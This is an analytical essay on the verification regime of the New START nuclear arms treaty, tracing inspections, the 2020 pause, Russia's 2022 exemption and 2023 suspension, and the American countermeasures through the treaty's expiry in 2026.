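The objection about covers was stronger. In 2005 the State Department reported that some Russian covers were too large for inspectors to confirm the number of warheads. New START still set no maximum size. It required in general terms that covers not hamper the count, and it let inspectors examine them beforehand. Large covers also mattered more under the new treaty, because inspectors now had to confirm an exact number of warheads rather than a maximum.

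The critics were also right that a neutron detector might miss a warhead made with highly enriched uranium, which gives off far fewer neutrons than plutonium. But this weakness predated New START, since the U.S. State Department also lists a neutron detector among START I's equipment.

Another complaint was that 24 hours, instead of nine, gave a host more time to hide or remove things. The freeze on movements still began within an hour, so a host that did this would have been breaking the treaty. But until the inspectors arrived, only national technical means could show whether the host was keeping to the freeze. The host also did not know which missile the team would choose. To be sure of avoiding detection, it would have had to remove the extra warheads from every overloaded missile at the base, which for missiles in silos would have meant opening the door of each silo.

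The critics also worried about scrapped missiles. Under START I, Americans could watch Russia destroy its mobile missiles. Under New START, they could inspect the debris only twice a year, and from only half of the first stages. The Heritage Foundation thought this might let Russia show the same debris again. The identifiers on the first stages made that harder but not impossible, because Russia applied them itself.

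The critics expected Russia to share telemetry from tests of its old missiles and encrypt telemetry from tests of its new ones, which they feared would reduce American knowledge of the new missiles. The Congressional Research Service noted that neither side needed telemetry to check any of New START's limits, though exchanging it would give each side some insight into what the other's missiles could do. Thielmann added that the tapes exchanged under START I had mostly confirmed or refined what analysts already knew.

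New START had weaker checks than START I on missile production, stored missiles, flight tests and the destruction of old weapons. It also allowed fewer separate inspection visits and gave hosts more time to prepare. Its checks on deployed forces were more intrusive, because each side had to declare how many warheads individual missiles carried and put an identifier on every missile and bomber. Thielmann called it "the most intrusive ever negotiated for active nuclear forces", which is fair for the counting of deployed warheads but not for the regime as a whole. START I protected better against a secret stock of mobile missiles, while New START protected better against extra warheads on declared missiles. Russia was building so few missiles in 2010 that extra warheads were probably the more realistic danger.

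### The record before visits stopped in 2020

Marshall Billingslea, President Donald Trump's envoy for arms control, revived the criticism in 2020, calling the verification regime weak. The Trump administration was seeking a broader agreement that would include China and cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. By then the United States and Russia had been inspecting each other under New START for nine years.

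The United States and Russia each used all 18 of their annual inspections in every completed year of the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service, for a total of 288 in the first eight years. By late November 2019, the United States had carried out 15 more and Russia 16, bringing the total to 319. Inspections continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, even as relations between the two governments deteriorated.

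By the same date, the two sides had exchanged 19,128 notifications about the location, movement and status of their weapons. They had also held 14 exhibitions by early 2018. In the treaty's first year, the United States displayed its B-1 and B-2 bombers. In November 2019, Russia showed American inspectors the Avangard, a new hypersonic glide vehicle carried by a ballistic missile.

The regular data exchanges let each government follow changes in the other's forces. Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads in February 2011 and 1,796 in September 2016. Some American analysts thought the increase meant that Russia might leave the treaty instead of reducing its forces. Others pointed out that the limits did not apply until February 2018 and that Russia was deploying new missiles faster than it was retiring old ones. At the deadline, Russia declared 1,444 warheads, about a hundred below the limit.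 The United States declared 1,800 in 2011 and 1,393 in September 2017.

The United States did not publicly accuse Russia of violating New START in these years. In January 2016, the State Department certified that Russia was complying, but said it had raised questions in the Bilateral Consultative Commission and through diplomatic channels about how Russia was carrying out the treaty. This record counts against the most alarming predictions of 2010, at least for the forces inspectors could see. It does not rule out missiles hidden elsewhere, the possibility New START's inspections were least able to test.

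Russia's main complaint was about American launch tubes and bombers that no longer counted towards the treaty's limits. To meet those limits, the United States had disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its 14 Trident missile submarines, or 56 in all. In 2015 it also began converting B-52 bombers to carry only conventional weapons, which was to remove 30 operational bombers from the count. On 5 February 2018, the day the limits took effect, the Russian foreign ministry said it could not verify that these changes permanently ruled out nuclear use.

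The United States declared 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers in September 2017, the most that New START allowed. If the 56 disabled tubes had still counted, the total would have been 56 over the limit, even before adding the converted bombers.

Russian inspectors had some access to the converted weapons. Up to five inspectors at a time could look into a disabled tube and compare it with the features the Americans had shown at an exhibition. They could confirm that the tube still could not launch a missile, but they could not tell by looking how long the Americans would need to make it work again.

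The treaty favoured the American position, because Russia could ask for a demonstration of the conversion method but could not object to it or require changes. Russia's concern was still reasonable, because the Americans had wanted rules that spared their submarines, and a converted tube is easier to restore than a scrapped one. Russia was worried about breakout, as were the American critics who objected to losing the monitors at Votkinsk.

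In March 2019, Anatoly Antonov, the Russian ambassador in Washington, said Russia would not discuss extending New START until the United States had dealt with the complaint. The treaty was due to expire in February 2021.

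## The 2020 pause and the failure to restart inspections in 2022

In March 2020, the United States and Russia agreed to stop New START inspections because of the coronavirus pandemic. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told the Russian state news agency TASS that the halt would last until 1 May (*Russia, US halt inspections under New START due to coronavirus outbreak*). Neither country inspected the other's nuclear forces again before the treaty expired in 2026.

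### A halt by mutual agreement

Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, confirmed the halt on 29 March. He said in TASS's *Decision on halting inspections under New START made upon mutual agreement* that the two governments had put their agreement in writing and that inspections would resume once the situation returned to normal. The governments had also postponed a March session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission. Kimball said that each side would keep its full quota of 18 inspections for the year, so both apparently expected to make up the missed visits.

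The last inspections took place in the winter of 2019–20. The two countries had carried out 319 by late November 2019, and the final total was 328, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an account published for the American Society of International Law. The last nine therefore took place between then and the halt. If both sides used up their quotas for the treaty year that ended in early February 2020, as they had in every earlier year, only four of the nine took place in the next treaty year.

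The data exchanges and notifications, which did not require travel, continued. The two governments sent each other about six notifications a day before the pandemic and about five a day from late November 2019 to August 2022. The second figure is estimated from the running total of 24,296 that *Russia Further Pauses New START Inspections* (Bugos, 2022) gives for 18 August 2022. Each side therefore kept receiving the other's figures but could no longer send inspectors to check them.

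### The 2021 extension

New START was due to expire on 5 February 2021. In 2019 Russia had refused to discuss an extension, but by March 2020 it was pressing for one, and Ryabkov planned to use the commission's next session to remind Washington that the treaty needed extending. President Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021, and two weeks later the two governments agreed to extend the treaty by five years, the longest period it allowed.

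The two governments do not seem to have made the extension conditional on restarting inspections. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* mentions no such condition. The right to inspect carried over with the rest of the treaty, but there is no sign that either government asked for a date for resuming inspections.

Washington probably had more leverage then than at any later point, because Russia wanted the extension. The United States could have offered a shorter one, or asked Russia to agree on a health standard for ending the pause. But it had two weeks to negotiate, and failure would have ended the data exchanges and the limits as well. It had also agreed to the halt and had no reason yet to suspect that Russia would refuse to lift it. Four Republican members of Congress later said that the Biden administration had acted "naively" in agreeing to the extension, but their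 criticism relies heavily on hindsight.

### Talks on restarting, and the war

The two governments began discussing how to resume inspections in mid-2021. Bugos describes these as talks on how to resume safely. They had produced no agreement by the time Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The war cannot explain those first eight months of failure, and the cause is unclear because the State Department said that it kept discussions about carrying out the treaty confidential. The Bilateral Consultative Commission met in October 2021, according to PBS's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections* (2023), but never again.

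After the invasion, the United States suspended the strategic stability dialogue, a separate series of talks that the two governments had meant to lead to negotiations on a successor to New START. Both sides kept carrying out the parts of the treaty that were still in operation. As Wan reports in *Bilateral and multilateral nuclear arms control*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, they exchanged data in March and September 2022. In April, Russia gave advance notice of a test of the Sarmat, its new heavy missile.

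Inspections were harder to revive because Western governments had responded to the invasion of Ukraine by closing their airspace to Russian aircraft and tightening visa rules. In June 2022 the United States decided not to renew what it called the "mutual pause".

### The dispute of August 2022

In early August, the United States notified Russia that it intended to carry out an inspection. On 8 August, Russia replied that it was temporarily exempting all its sites from inspection, including those where it might have to exhibit weapons. (The American Society of International Law's account puts the American notice on 8 August and the exemption a day later, but the Russian foreign ministry announced the exemption on the 8th.)

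Russia relied on a clause in the treaty's protocol that allows exemptions "in exceptional cases, and for purposes not inconsistent with the Treaty" (quoted in dfnc.ru's *Temporary Measures*). The State Department later argued that the clause covered specific problems at specific sites, and that Russia had named neither a problem nor a site. The State Department's reading is more convincing, because the right to inspect would mean very little if the other side could exempt every site for as long as a political dispute lasted.

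The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022) set out the reasons for the exemption:

- Normal flights between Russia and the United States had stopped, and American allies and partners had closed their airspace to the planes that carried Russian inspectors. Russia said it had raised this with the countries concerned and received no answer.
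- Countries on the possible routes had tightened their visa rules for Russian inspectors and aircrews.
- American inspectors and crews faced no such obstacles on the way to Russia, so restarting inspections would in practice give only the United States access.
- The pandemic was still dangerous. The ministry cited more than 120,000 new cases and 300 to 400 deaths a day in the United States.

The ministry called the exemption temporary and promised to cancel it "immediately" once the two sides had solved these problems.

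Ryabkov was angrier. He said the American notice had triggered the decision and, in the circumstances, "looked like an outright provocation", TASS reported on 9 August. Russia had thought the Americans wanted to work out a way for both sides to inspect despite the travel restrictions. Instead, he said in The Star's *Russia accuses US of 'provocative' weapons inspection move* (2022), they had presented Russia with a "fait accompli" and tried to inspect "without prior notice". The last charge makes little sense, because the Americans had given notice. He presumably meant that they had not first agreed terms for restarting. But the treaty did not require them to, and short-notice inspections would be of little use if the host had to approve each one.

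The complaint about travel was more serious. The U.S. State Department answered it in detail in *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023), saying that Russian inspectors had the visas they needed, their designated planes had workable routes, they could also take commercial flights, and no sanctions prevented them from inspecting. The fact sheet dates from March 2023, so it does not settle whether the routes were open seven months earlier.

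The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Russia's Suspension of Nuclear Weapons Inspections Is Latest Blow to Arms Control* called the Russian explanation disingenuous, because governments could exempt treaty inspectors from their flight bans and visa rules. Such exemptions were possible, but some had to come from third countries, which Russia said had ignored its requests.

American intelligence analysts thought the travel problem was real but secondary. Four days after the Russian announcement, the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, completed a classified memorandum on Russia's motives, *Nuclear Arms Control Takes Back Seat to the War in Ukraine* (2022). The government declassified it in 2024 with passages blacked out. The council judged that Russia had probably stopped inspections out of frustration with American military and intelligence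 support for Ukraine, and that citing COVID-19 and flight restrictions would let Russia keep stalling and blame the United States. But it also listed among the probable reasons Russia's doubts about whether it could get its own inspectors to America.

The council did not expect Russia to abandon the treaty, and thought Russia could allow inspections again when it believed conditions had improved. Russia's behaviour that month was consistent with this view. At a UN conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia and the United States accepted draft wording that committed them to implement New START in full and negotiate a successor. Russia then blocked the final document for unrelated reasons.

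The United States then made resuming inspections a condition for further talks. "The first step is to resume inspections," a National Security Council spokesperson said on 1 September, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*. The condition gave Washington little leverage because the intelligence council had already concluded that Russia was not interested in such talks in the near term.

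### The cancelled meeting in Cairo

The two governments agreed to discuss inspections at a session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission in Cairo, starting on 29 November 2022. Russia called it off the day before, according to *Russia Delays Meeting on New START* (Bugos, 2022). Ryabkov blamed both the war and American failures to carry out the treaty. "This is not a cancellation, but a postponement," he said, though he later said that the meeting had "just been canceled". He also said the decision came from "the political level", which suggests that the diplomats responsible for the treaty had been ready to meet.

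The State Department said that every topic Russia had asked to discuss was on the agenda. If so, Russia gave up a chance to press its complaints about travel and the converted American weapons. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, gave a broader reason in early December, saying it was impossible to discuss strategic stability while ignoring what was happening in Ukraine.

The protocol required the commission to meet within 45 days of the date requested. Counted from 29 November, the deadline was 13 January 2023. Russia had not agreed to a new date by then.

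### What the United States alleged in January 2023

On 31 January 2023, the State Department told Congress that it could not certify that Russia was complying with New START, the first time the United States had accused Russia of violating the treaty. Congressional Republicans had been pressing for an answer. In *New START Letter 2023*, McCaul (2023) had asked for a special compliance assessment by that date that would cover whether Russia had exceeded any of the treaty's limits since 2020.

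The department alleged two violations. Russia had refused to allow inspections, and it had failed to hold a commission session within the 45 days.

The State Department listed Russia's compliance with the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads as a concern but did not allege that Russia had exceeded it, the Arms Control Association notes. Russia had declared 1,549 warheads in September 2022, and without inspections the department could not determine that Russia had stayed within the limit throughout the year. It thought Russia was probably under the limit at the end of 2022. If Russia had exceeded the limit earlier in the year, the department did not think the excess had been militarily significant, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The department also found no strategic imbalance between the two countries and no threat to American national security interests.

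The U.S. State Department said that Russia could easily correct both violations by admitting inspectors and attending a meeting. Russia did neither, and two years later the department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) again listed both failures.

The Russian Foreign Ministry replied on 8 February in its *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023). It still insisted that the exemption was temporary and lawful, and repeated that American restrictions had kept Russian inspectors out. It also repeated its complaint that the United States had improperly left more than 100 converted launchers and bombers out of the count. Inspections were Russia's main way of checking those weapons. The State Department said that the two sides had already agreed on extra voluntary measures to address Russia's concerns about the launch tubes,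 which Russian inspectors could use on their next visit.

By February, Russia wanted much more than flights and visas. In August the ministry had promised to lift the exemption once the two sides had solved the practical problems, but now it ruled out any concession until Washington changed its "hostile policy" towards Russia. It cited the American aim of inflicting a "strategic defeat" on Russia in Ukraine, and said that Ukraine, with American help, had tried to strike the strategic sites that the Americans wanted to inspect. Two days earlier, Ryabkov had said it was hard to imagine American officers visiting Russian bases as "representatives of a party to the conflict", according to TASS's *Hard to imagine US inspecting Russian military sites amid Ukraine conflict* (2023).

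### Would the war have ended inspections anyway?

One explanation for the loss of inspections is that the 2020 pause interrupted a routine. Inspections had continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, when stopping them would have meant turning away a team that both governments expected. In 2022 Russia only had to decline to restart them, and it could cite health and travel as reasons. The parts of the treaty that the pandemic had not interrupted also continued to work better. The two sides exchanged another 1,153 notifications between 18 August 2022 and 1 February 2023, about seven a day, while Russia was refusing inspections and the commission meeting.

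The pause may also have made the travel problem worse. By early 2022 there had been no inspections for two years, so the countries closing their airspace had no regular inspection flights to exempt. If Russian inspectors had still been flying to the United States every few weeks, those countries would have had a practical reason to exempt the flights from the start.

But notifications are a poor comparison, because a government can send a message about a missile without letting its enemy's ally look at it, and Russia found the visits intolerable in wartime. Had inspections still been running in February 2022, they would have faced the same flight bans. When the United States pressed to resume inspections in August, Russia refused openly and almost at once, so it was evidently willing to accept the political consequences.

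The strongest evidence that the war would have ended inspections comes from February 2023. When Russia suspended its participation in the treaty that month, it also stopped the data exchanges and most notifications, even though these had continued while inspections were paused. *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023) quotes the analyst Andrey Baklitskiy, who wrote at the time that "whatever insulation there was between arms control and U.S.-Russian relations is gone".

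Inspections would therefore probably have ended by February 2023 even without the pandemic, but the pause prevented those that could have taken place before then. At the usual rate, each side would have carried out about 35 inspections between the halt and the invasion, and perhaps up to 18 more in the following year if Russia had allowed them. The United States would then have had much more recent knowledge of Russian forces when inspections ended.

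Records of the confidential talks of 2021 and early 2022 would help to test this conclusion. If health rules were the only obstacle and the two sides were close to settling them, inspections could well have been under way when the war began, and the pause would matter more. If Russia was already inventing obstacles in 2021, the refusal began before the war, and neither explanation is adequate. Russian documents from the months between the invasion and the American notice would help even more. If Russia decided in March 2022 to keep American inspectors out for the duration of the war, better flights and visas could not have saved inspections. If Russian officials were told to reach a deal on travel and the order was reversed in August, that would suggest Russia might have accepted inspections had the United States agreed terms before sending the notice.

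## Russia's 2023 suspension and the American response

On 21 February 2023, President Vladimir Putin announced in an address to parliament that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. He stressed that it was not withdrawing. Both houses of parliament approved the law the next day, and the suspension took effect when Putin signed it on 28 February.

Withdrawal would have ended the treaty three months later and freed both countries from its limits. Russia instead suspended its participation, which allowed it to stop sharing information while the United States, which did not withdraw either, kept its forces within the limits.

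The Russian Foreign Ministry promised the same day that Russia would keep to the treaty's central limits for as long as the treaty lasted. Those limits were 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. The ministry said Russia would also keep warning the United States of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Both countries soon tested intercontinental ballistic missiles, Russia in April and the United States a week later, the Arms Control Association noted.

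### What stopped and what continued

| | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Exempted all its sites on 8 August 2022 and did not readmit inspectors | Said it was ready to host Russians from June 2022; revoked their visas on 1 June 2023 |
| Commission meetings | Called off the session of November 2022; rejected a proposal to meet in March 2023 | Kept offering to meet |
| Twice-yearly data | Sent none on 30 March 2023 | Sent none on 30 March 2023 |
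| Notifications of changes and movements | Stopped on 28 February 2023 | Stopped on 1 June 2023 |
| Telemetry | Refused to meet to agree on an exchange for 2023 | Said on 1 June 2023 that it would provide none |
| Warnings of missile launches | Promised to continue | Continued |
| Central limits | Promised to observe them | Continued to observe them |

Inspections and commission meetings had ended before Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023. The suspension also deprived the United States of the figures for each base and the running record of where missiles and launchers were, which inspectors would have checked.

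### Russia's reasons

Putin's main argument concerned Ukraine. Earlier that month, NATO had called on Russia to carry out the treaty again and admit inspectors. In the Kremlin's transcript (2023), Putin said that the West was directly involved in Ukrainian attempts to strike Russia's bomber bases, and that NATO specialists had helped to equip and update the drones used in them. The same countries now wanted to inspect Russian defence sites, which he said "simply sounds insane". He had signed an order a week earlier putting new land-based strategic weapons on combat duty, and he asked whether the Americans expected to look at those too.

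The Foreign Ministry described the attacks as American attempts to probe the defences of sites listed under the treaty. Neither Putin nor the ministry offered evidence that the United States had helped carry them out. In its March 2023 fact sheet, the U.S. State Department did not address the drone accusation. It said inspections did not threaten Russian security, because the treaty gave the host country the means to protect its sites.

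The Americans had the better case on the military risk. Satellites can photograph bombers parked on an airfield, and the two countries had told each other for decades where their bases were. Inspectors might have seen bomb damage or new air defences at close range, but Russian escorts accompanied them everywhere.

The political objection was stronger, since few governments at war would want to host officers from a country arming their enemy. The Soviet Union had let American monitors into Votkinsk in July 1988, while the United States was arming the guerrillas fighting Soviet troops in Afghanistan. But the guerrillas were not attacking Soviet nuclear bases, and Gorbachev wanted better relations with Washington.

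Putin also complained that Russia could not inspect American sites. He said the United States had ignored Russia's "repeated applications" or rejected them on formal pretexts. The State Department said that Russia had not given notice of any plan to send an inspection team since 25 February 2020. Both statements can be true only if Putin meant requests about visas and flights rather than formal notices of inspection.

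Putin's third complaint was about British and French nuclear weapons. He argued that NATO, by issuing a joint statement about New START, had in effect asked to join it. He said that before Russia discussed returning, it would need to know how to account for the British and French arsenals. This was a weak argument for suspending the treaty, because an alliance can urge a country to keep an agreement without becoming a party to it. Britain and France already had nuclear weapons when Russia signed New START in 2010, and the treaty did not count them.

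The ministry also cited missile defence. When Russia signed New START, it declared that the treaty could last only if the United States did not build up its missile defences, and the ministry now said that the United States had built them up. The Arms Control Association points out that such declarations were not legally binding. The Soviet Union had made a similar one under START I, saying that an American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would be grounds for leaving START I. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, but Russia stayed in START I.

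Finally, the ministry repeated its old complaint about the converted American launchers and bombers.

American officials rejected Russia's justification for the suspension. President Biden called the suspension a "big mistake", and the State Department said the war did not excuse Russia from its obligations. Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, said the decision only showed how important it was to support Ukraine, according to Bugos.

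### Whether Russia could legally suspend the treaty

New START let either country withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests. The country had to describe those events in a formal notice, and the treaty would end three months after the other country received it. The treaty had no clause on suspension.

Russia therefore had to rely on the general law of treaties, which the 1969 Vienna Convention sets out. Chatham House's *Nuclear stability for all put at risk by Putin's speech* (2023) notes that Russia is a party to the convention, while the United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it. The difference mattered little, because the convention's main rules on suspension largely reflect customary law, which binds both countries.

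Countries can suspend a treaty if its terms allow it or if all the parties agree, as the law blog Opinio Juris explained in *Russia “Suspends” Participation in Conventional Forces Treaty* (2007), about an earlier Russian suspension. New START's terms did not provide for suspension, and the United States did not agree to it. The Russian Foreign Ministry instead claimed that the United States had committed a material breach and that circumstances had fundamentally changed.

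A party to a two-country treaty may suspend it if the other commits a material breach, which is a violation of something essential to the treaty's purpose. The ministry's clearest example was the converted launchers and bombers. The State Department replied that these could no longer use nuclear weapons and that it had demonstrated the conversions to Russia, as the treaty required. Russia also weakened its claim by agreeing in 2021 to extend the treaty for five years, after complaining publicly about the conversions in 2018.

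The rule on changed circumstances is deliberately narrow. It applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis for their consent, and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. The ministry argued that New START's preamble committed both countries to mutual trust and indivisible security, that Russia would not have signed without those principles, and that the United States was now openly seeking Russia's "strategic defeat".

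Parsie (2024), in *Has New START Reached a Dead End?*, reports the response of Rose Gottemoeller and Marshall Brown, two of the treaty's American negotiators, who argued that aid to Ukraine changed neither the basis nor the extent of Russia's obligations. In their view, Russia still had to meet the same requirements as before, such as reporting its missiles and hosting visits.

Russia's argument had two further difficulties. A country cannot rely on a change that results from its own breach of an obligation to the other party, and the American policy Russia objected to was a response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russia had also described itself as "fully committed" to the treaty in August 2022, six months into the war. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* records that Russia reaffirmed its "unwavering commitment" on 8 February 2023, less than two weeks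 before Putin's speech.

Russia's strongest argument would have been a narrower one. If American intelligence was supporting drone attacks on a Russian bomber base, hosting American inspectors there was arguably more burdensome than before. That could justify keeping inspectors away from particular bases for a time, but not withholding a list of missiles.

Russia could also have argued that a right to withdraw includes a lesser right to suspend. In 2007 it had suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, aircraft and other non-nuclear weapons and likewise had no suspension clause. Opinio Juris' *Russian Treaty Lawyers Work Lots of Overtime* (2007) observed that the Russian case seemed to depend on reading the withdrawal clause this way, although that clause required 150 days' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events prompting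 withdrawal. New START required three months' notice of withdrawal, but Russia stopped sending notifications under the treaty one week after Putin's speech. A country that withdraws also gives up the treaty's benefits, but Russia hoped to keep the limits on American forces.

Russia's legal case was weak, but no court was going to rule on it. The United States never recognised Russia's 2007 suspension of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe either, and Chatham House says this did not materially change Russia's actions.

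The legal validity of Russia's suspension affected how the United States could respond. IDSA's *Implications of the New START Suspension* discusses Article 72 of the Vienna Convention, under which a valid suspension releases both parties from performing the suspended obligations towards each other. Had Washington accepted Russia's claim, it could have stopped sending data without further justification, but Russia's observance of the limits might have become purely voluntary. By calling the suspension invalid, the United States could insist that Russia was still bound by the whole treaty, but it then needed a legal reason for withholding anything itself.

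### The American countermeasures

A countermeasure is a normally illegal act that a country may take in response to another's breach, to get it to comply again. It must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. A National Security Council spokesperson used this reasoning in March 2023, saying that Russia's suspension was invalid, so Russia was in breach and the United States could withhold data in response. A senior official said this let Washington respond "without actually suspending the treaty ourselves".

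The United States kept sending its daily notifications for three months after Russia stopped sending its own. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists what the United States withheld and when.

The United States took its first countermeasure on 30 March, when the twice-yearly data were due. After confirming that Russia would send no data, it withheld its own. On 15 May, however, it published its totals as of 1 March: 1,419 deployed warheads, 662 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. These totals were a small part of what Russia would normally have received, and the State Department presented their release as a contribution to transparency.

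In late May, American and Russian officials discussed the treaty. Moscow "refused to change their current course", a State Department official said afterwards, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. On 1 June, Washington announced three more measures:

- It stopped notifying Russia of the status and location of missiles, launchers and other items covered by the treaty.
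- It revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrews, refused pending applications, and cancelled the standing clearances for Russian inspection planes.
- It said it would not provide telemetry from its missile tests.

Withholding telemetry was barely a countermeasure, because the treaty required the two sides to exchange it only for a number of launches agreed each year in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, and Russia would not meet. As the State Department pointed out, the United States had no duty to provide telemetry unilaterally.

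Washington told Russia about the measures in advance and offered to reverse them if Russia complied again. Washington also continued to notify Russia of launches under the 1988 agreement and of major strategic exercises under a 1989 agreement.

American officials gave two reasons for the measures. The legal reason was to bring Russia back into compliance. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in June that the measures would also ensure Russia did not "receive benefits from a treaty they refuse to abide by". This second aim was much easier to achieve because it did not depend on Russia changing its position.

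### What answering in kind achieved

Russia did not resume participation in New START. In January 2025 the U.S. State Department (2025) reported that Russia had continued to violate several of the treaty's provisions throughout 2024.

The June measures did not cause that refusal. The Moscow Times (2023) reported that in mid-May, before Washington announced the measures, Ryabkov said even formal moves to resume talks would break the Russian law on the suspension. He also repeated the demand that the United States first change its policy towards Russia.

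Withholding information from a government puts pressure on it only if it wants the information badly enough. Russia must have known in February that it might lose the American data if it suspended its participation in the treaty, and it did so anyway. It also probably needed the data less than Washington needed Russia's, because the United States discloses so much about its nuclear forces in budget documents and congressional hearings.

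In *Next Steps in Arms Control?*, Dodge (2025) thought it extremely unlikely that the Russians cared about losing the visas or the notifications, and said that losing the telemetry did not matter at all because New START allowed each side to encrypt it. This overstates the point about telemetry, because the treaty still provided for exchanges of some recordings. But Dodge's broader judgement that these losses mattered little to Russia fits what happened. Dodge wanted the United States to penalise Russia outside arms control, in ways that would weaken its war effort in Ukraine. That would have put more pressure on Russia, but it would also have supported Moscow's claim that the treaty could not be separated from the war.

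Russia's conditions for returning were also too vague to negotiate. The Foreign Ministry wanted "general de-escalation", and Putin wanted British and French weapons taken into account. Bugos (2023), in *Russia Suspends New START*, took Putin's speech to mean that Washington would have to cut off support for Ukraine. The Biden administration was not going to do that to restore inspections, and nothing it could offer within the treaty came close to meeting Russia's conditions.

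Russia had reason to return to the treaty. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German specialists, argued in December 2023 that a working treaty would let Russia pursue its complaint about the converted launchers and let the United States ask about new kinds of Russian weapons. But the commission saw no sign that Moscow was ready to talk. Russia had the same incentive in February, when it suspended its participation.

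*Treaties in Limbo*, a student blog post from the Fordham International Law Journal, says that the countermeasures compounded the loss of transparency. They did reduce what Russia could learn about American forces, but not what the Americans could learn about Russian forces, because Russia had already stopped providing that information. Russian planners, knowing less, might assume the worst about American deployments. The published totals and the launch warnings reduced that danger but did not remove it.

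It was still reasonable for the United States to withhold data and notifications. If it had kept sending them, Russia would have had the full benefit of the exchange while giving nothing back, and even less reason to resume. Washington had already tried three months of one-sided notifications, and this restraint had not changed Russia's mind.

Revoking the visas is harder to defend. Russia had shown no sign of wanting to send a team, so it lost access it was not using. The revocation also undermined one of Washington's best arguments. In March the State Department could say that nothing was stopping Russian inspectors from visiting, but from June the United States itself was keeping them out, although it promised to let them in once Russia complied.

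The American countermeasures were less reversible in practice than in law. Officials could reissue visas in days and send a new database at any time. But notifications help preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what each monitored item is and where it has been. Once both sides had stopped sending them, the record had a gap, and each side would have had to recheck more of the other's forces if the treaty had resumed.

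### Keeping arms control separate from other disputes

Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, responded to the suspension by saying that Washington was ready to discuss strategic arms limits "irrespective of anything else going on in the world or in our relationship". Diplomats call this approach compartmentalisation. Its rationale is that nuclear weapons are so destructive that two countries should cooperate to limit them even, and perhaps especially, when they are otherwise enemies.

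Arms control was never completely separate from other disputes between Washington and Moscow. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the US Senate did not ratify SALT II after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The Biden administration had itself suspended strategic talks over Ukraine and then made inspections a condition for further talks. National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan dropped the preconditions in June 2023, when he offered to discuss managing nuclear risks and what would follow New START, but by then Moscow had preconditions of its own.

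Ryabkov rejected compartmentalisation by name that year, telling TASS that Russia could not discuss arms control on that basis because it meant singling out the issues that interested the United States and setting aside others equally important to Russia. The Foreign Ministry had made the same point in February, calling arms control "inseparable from the geopolitical, military and strategic reality".

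This complaint has some merit. Deciding which subjects to keep separate is a negotiating choice, and an agenda confined to inspections and warhead limits left out missile defence and the British and French arsenals. But Russia had accepted that agenda when it signed New START, and again when it extended the treaty in 2021. In January 2022, a month before the invasion, it joined the other permanent members of the UN Security Council in promising to comply with its arms control agreements. Parsie argues that Russia stayed in the treaty but made its compliance depend on American concessions, hoping to change American policy on Ukraine.

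Russia was also selective about what it linked to the war. It cited the war in denying Americans access to its bases and data, but it promised to keep giving launch warnings and observing the central limits, which restrained the United States as well. Neither promise required Russia to admit Americans or tell them where its missiles were.

China made a similar link in 2024, when it suspended its strategic stability talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. On 3 February 2026, two days before New START expired, Ryabkov was still asking for "far-reaching shifts" in American policy towards Russia before the two countries could hold such talks.

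## What could be known without inspectors, 2020 to 2026

From March 2020 until New START expired in February 2026, the United States had to judge the size of Russia's nuclear forces without on-site inspections. Russia kept supplying data and notifications for the first three years. After that it gave notice only of missile launches, and American analysts had to rely on national technical means and other intelligence. The State Department's regular reports to Congress on Russian compliance give a rough measure of how much the United States could still find out.

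### How the State Department's confidence changed

| Period | What Russia still provided | The department's finding on the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Data and notifications | Certified that Russia was complying with the treaty |
| 2022 | Data and notifications | Could not determine that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit all year; thought it was probably under the limit at the end |
| To 1 July 2023 | Launch warnings only, from 28 February | No significant activity above the limits, but American confidence would fall |
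| 2024 | Launch warnings only | "High confidence" that there was no large-scale breach; a small excess of warheads possible for part of the year |

The department certified in early 2022 that Russia was complying, although there had been no inspections for almost two years. Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, quotes the certification disapprovingly in *Trust Without Verification* (2022). He has long argued that the treaty was too hard to verify.

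A year later the department could not repeat the certification. Russia was refusing to host inspectors, and the department was also unsure whether Russia was within the warhead limit. It said Russia was very close to the limit and cited an "inability to spot-check the accuracy of Russian warhead declarations" (The Washington Times, 2023). Russia had declared 1,549 warheads, so two more would have put it over. In February 2018 it had declared about a hundred fewer, and an error of a few dozen would not have put it over the limit. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the department now had "less confidence in the accuracy of Russia's declarations".

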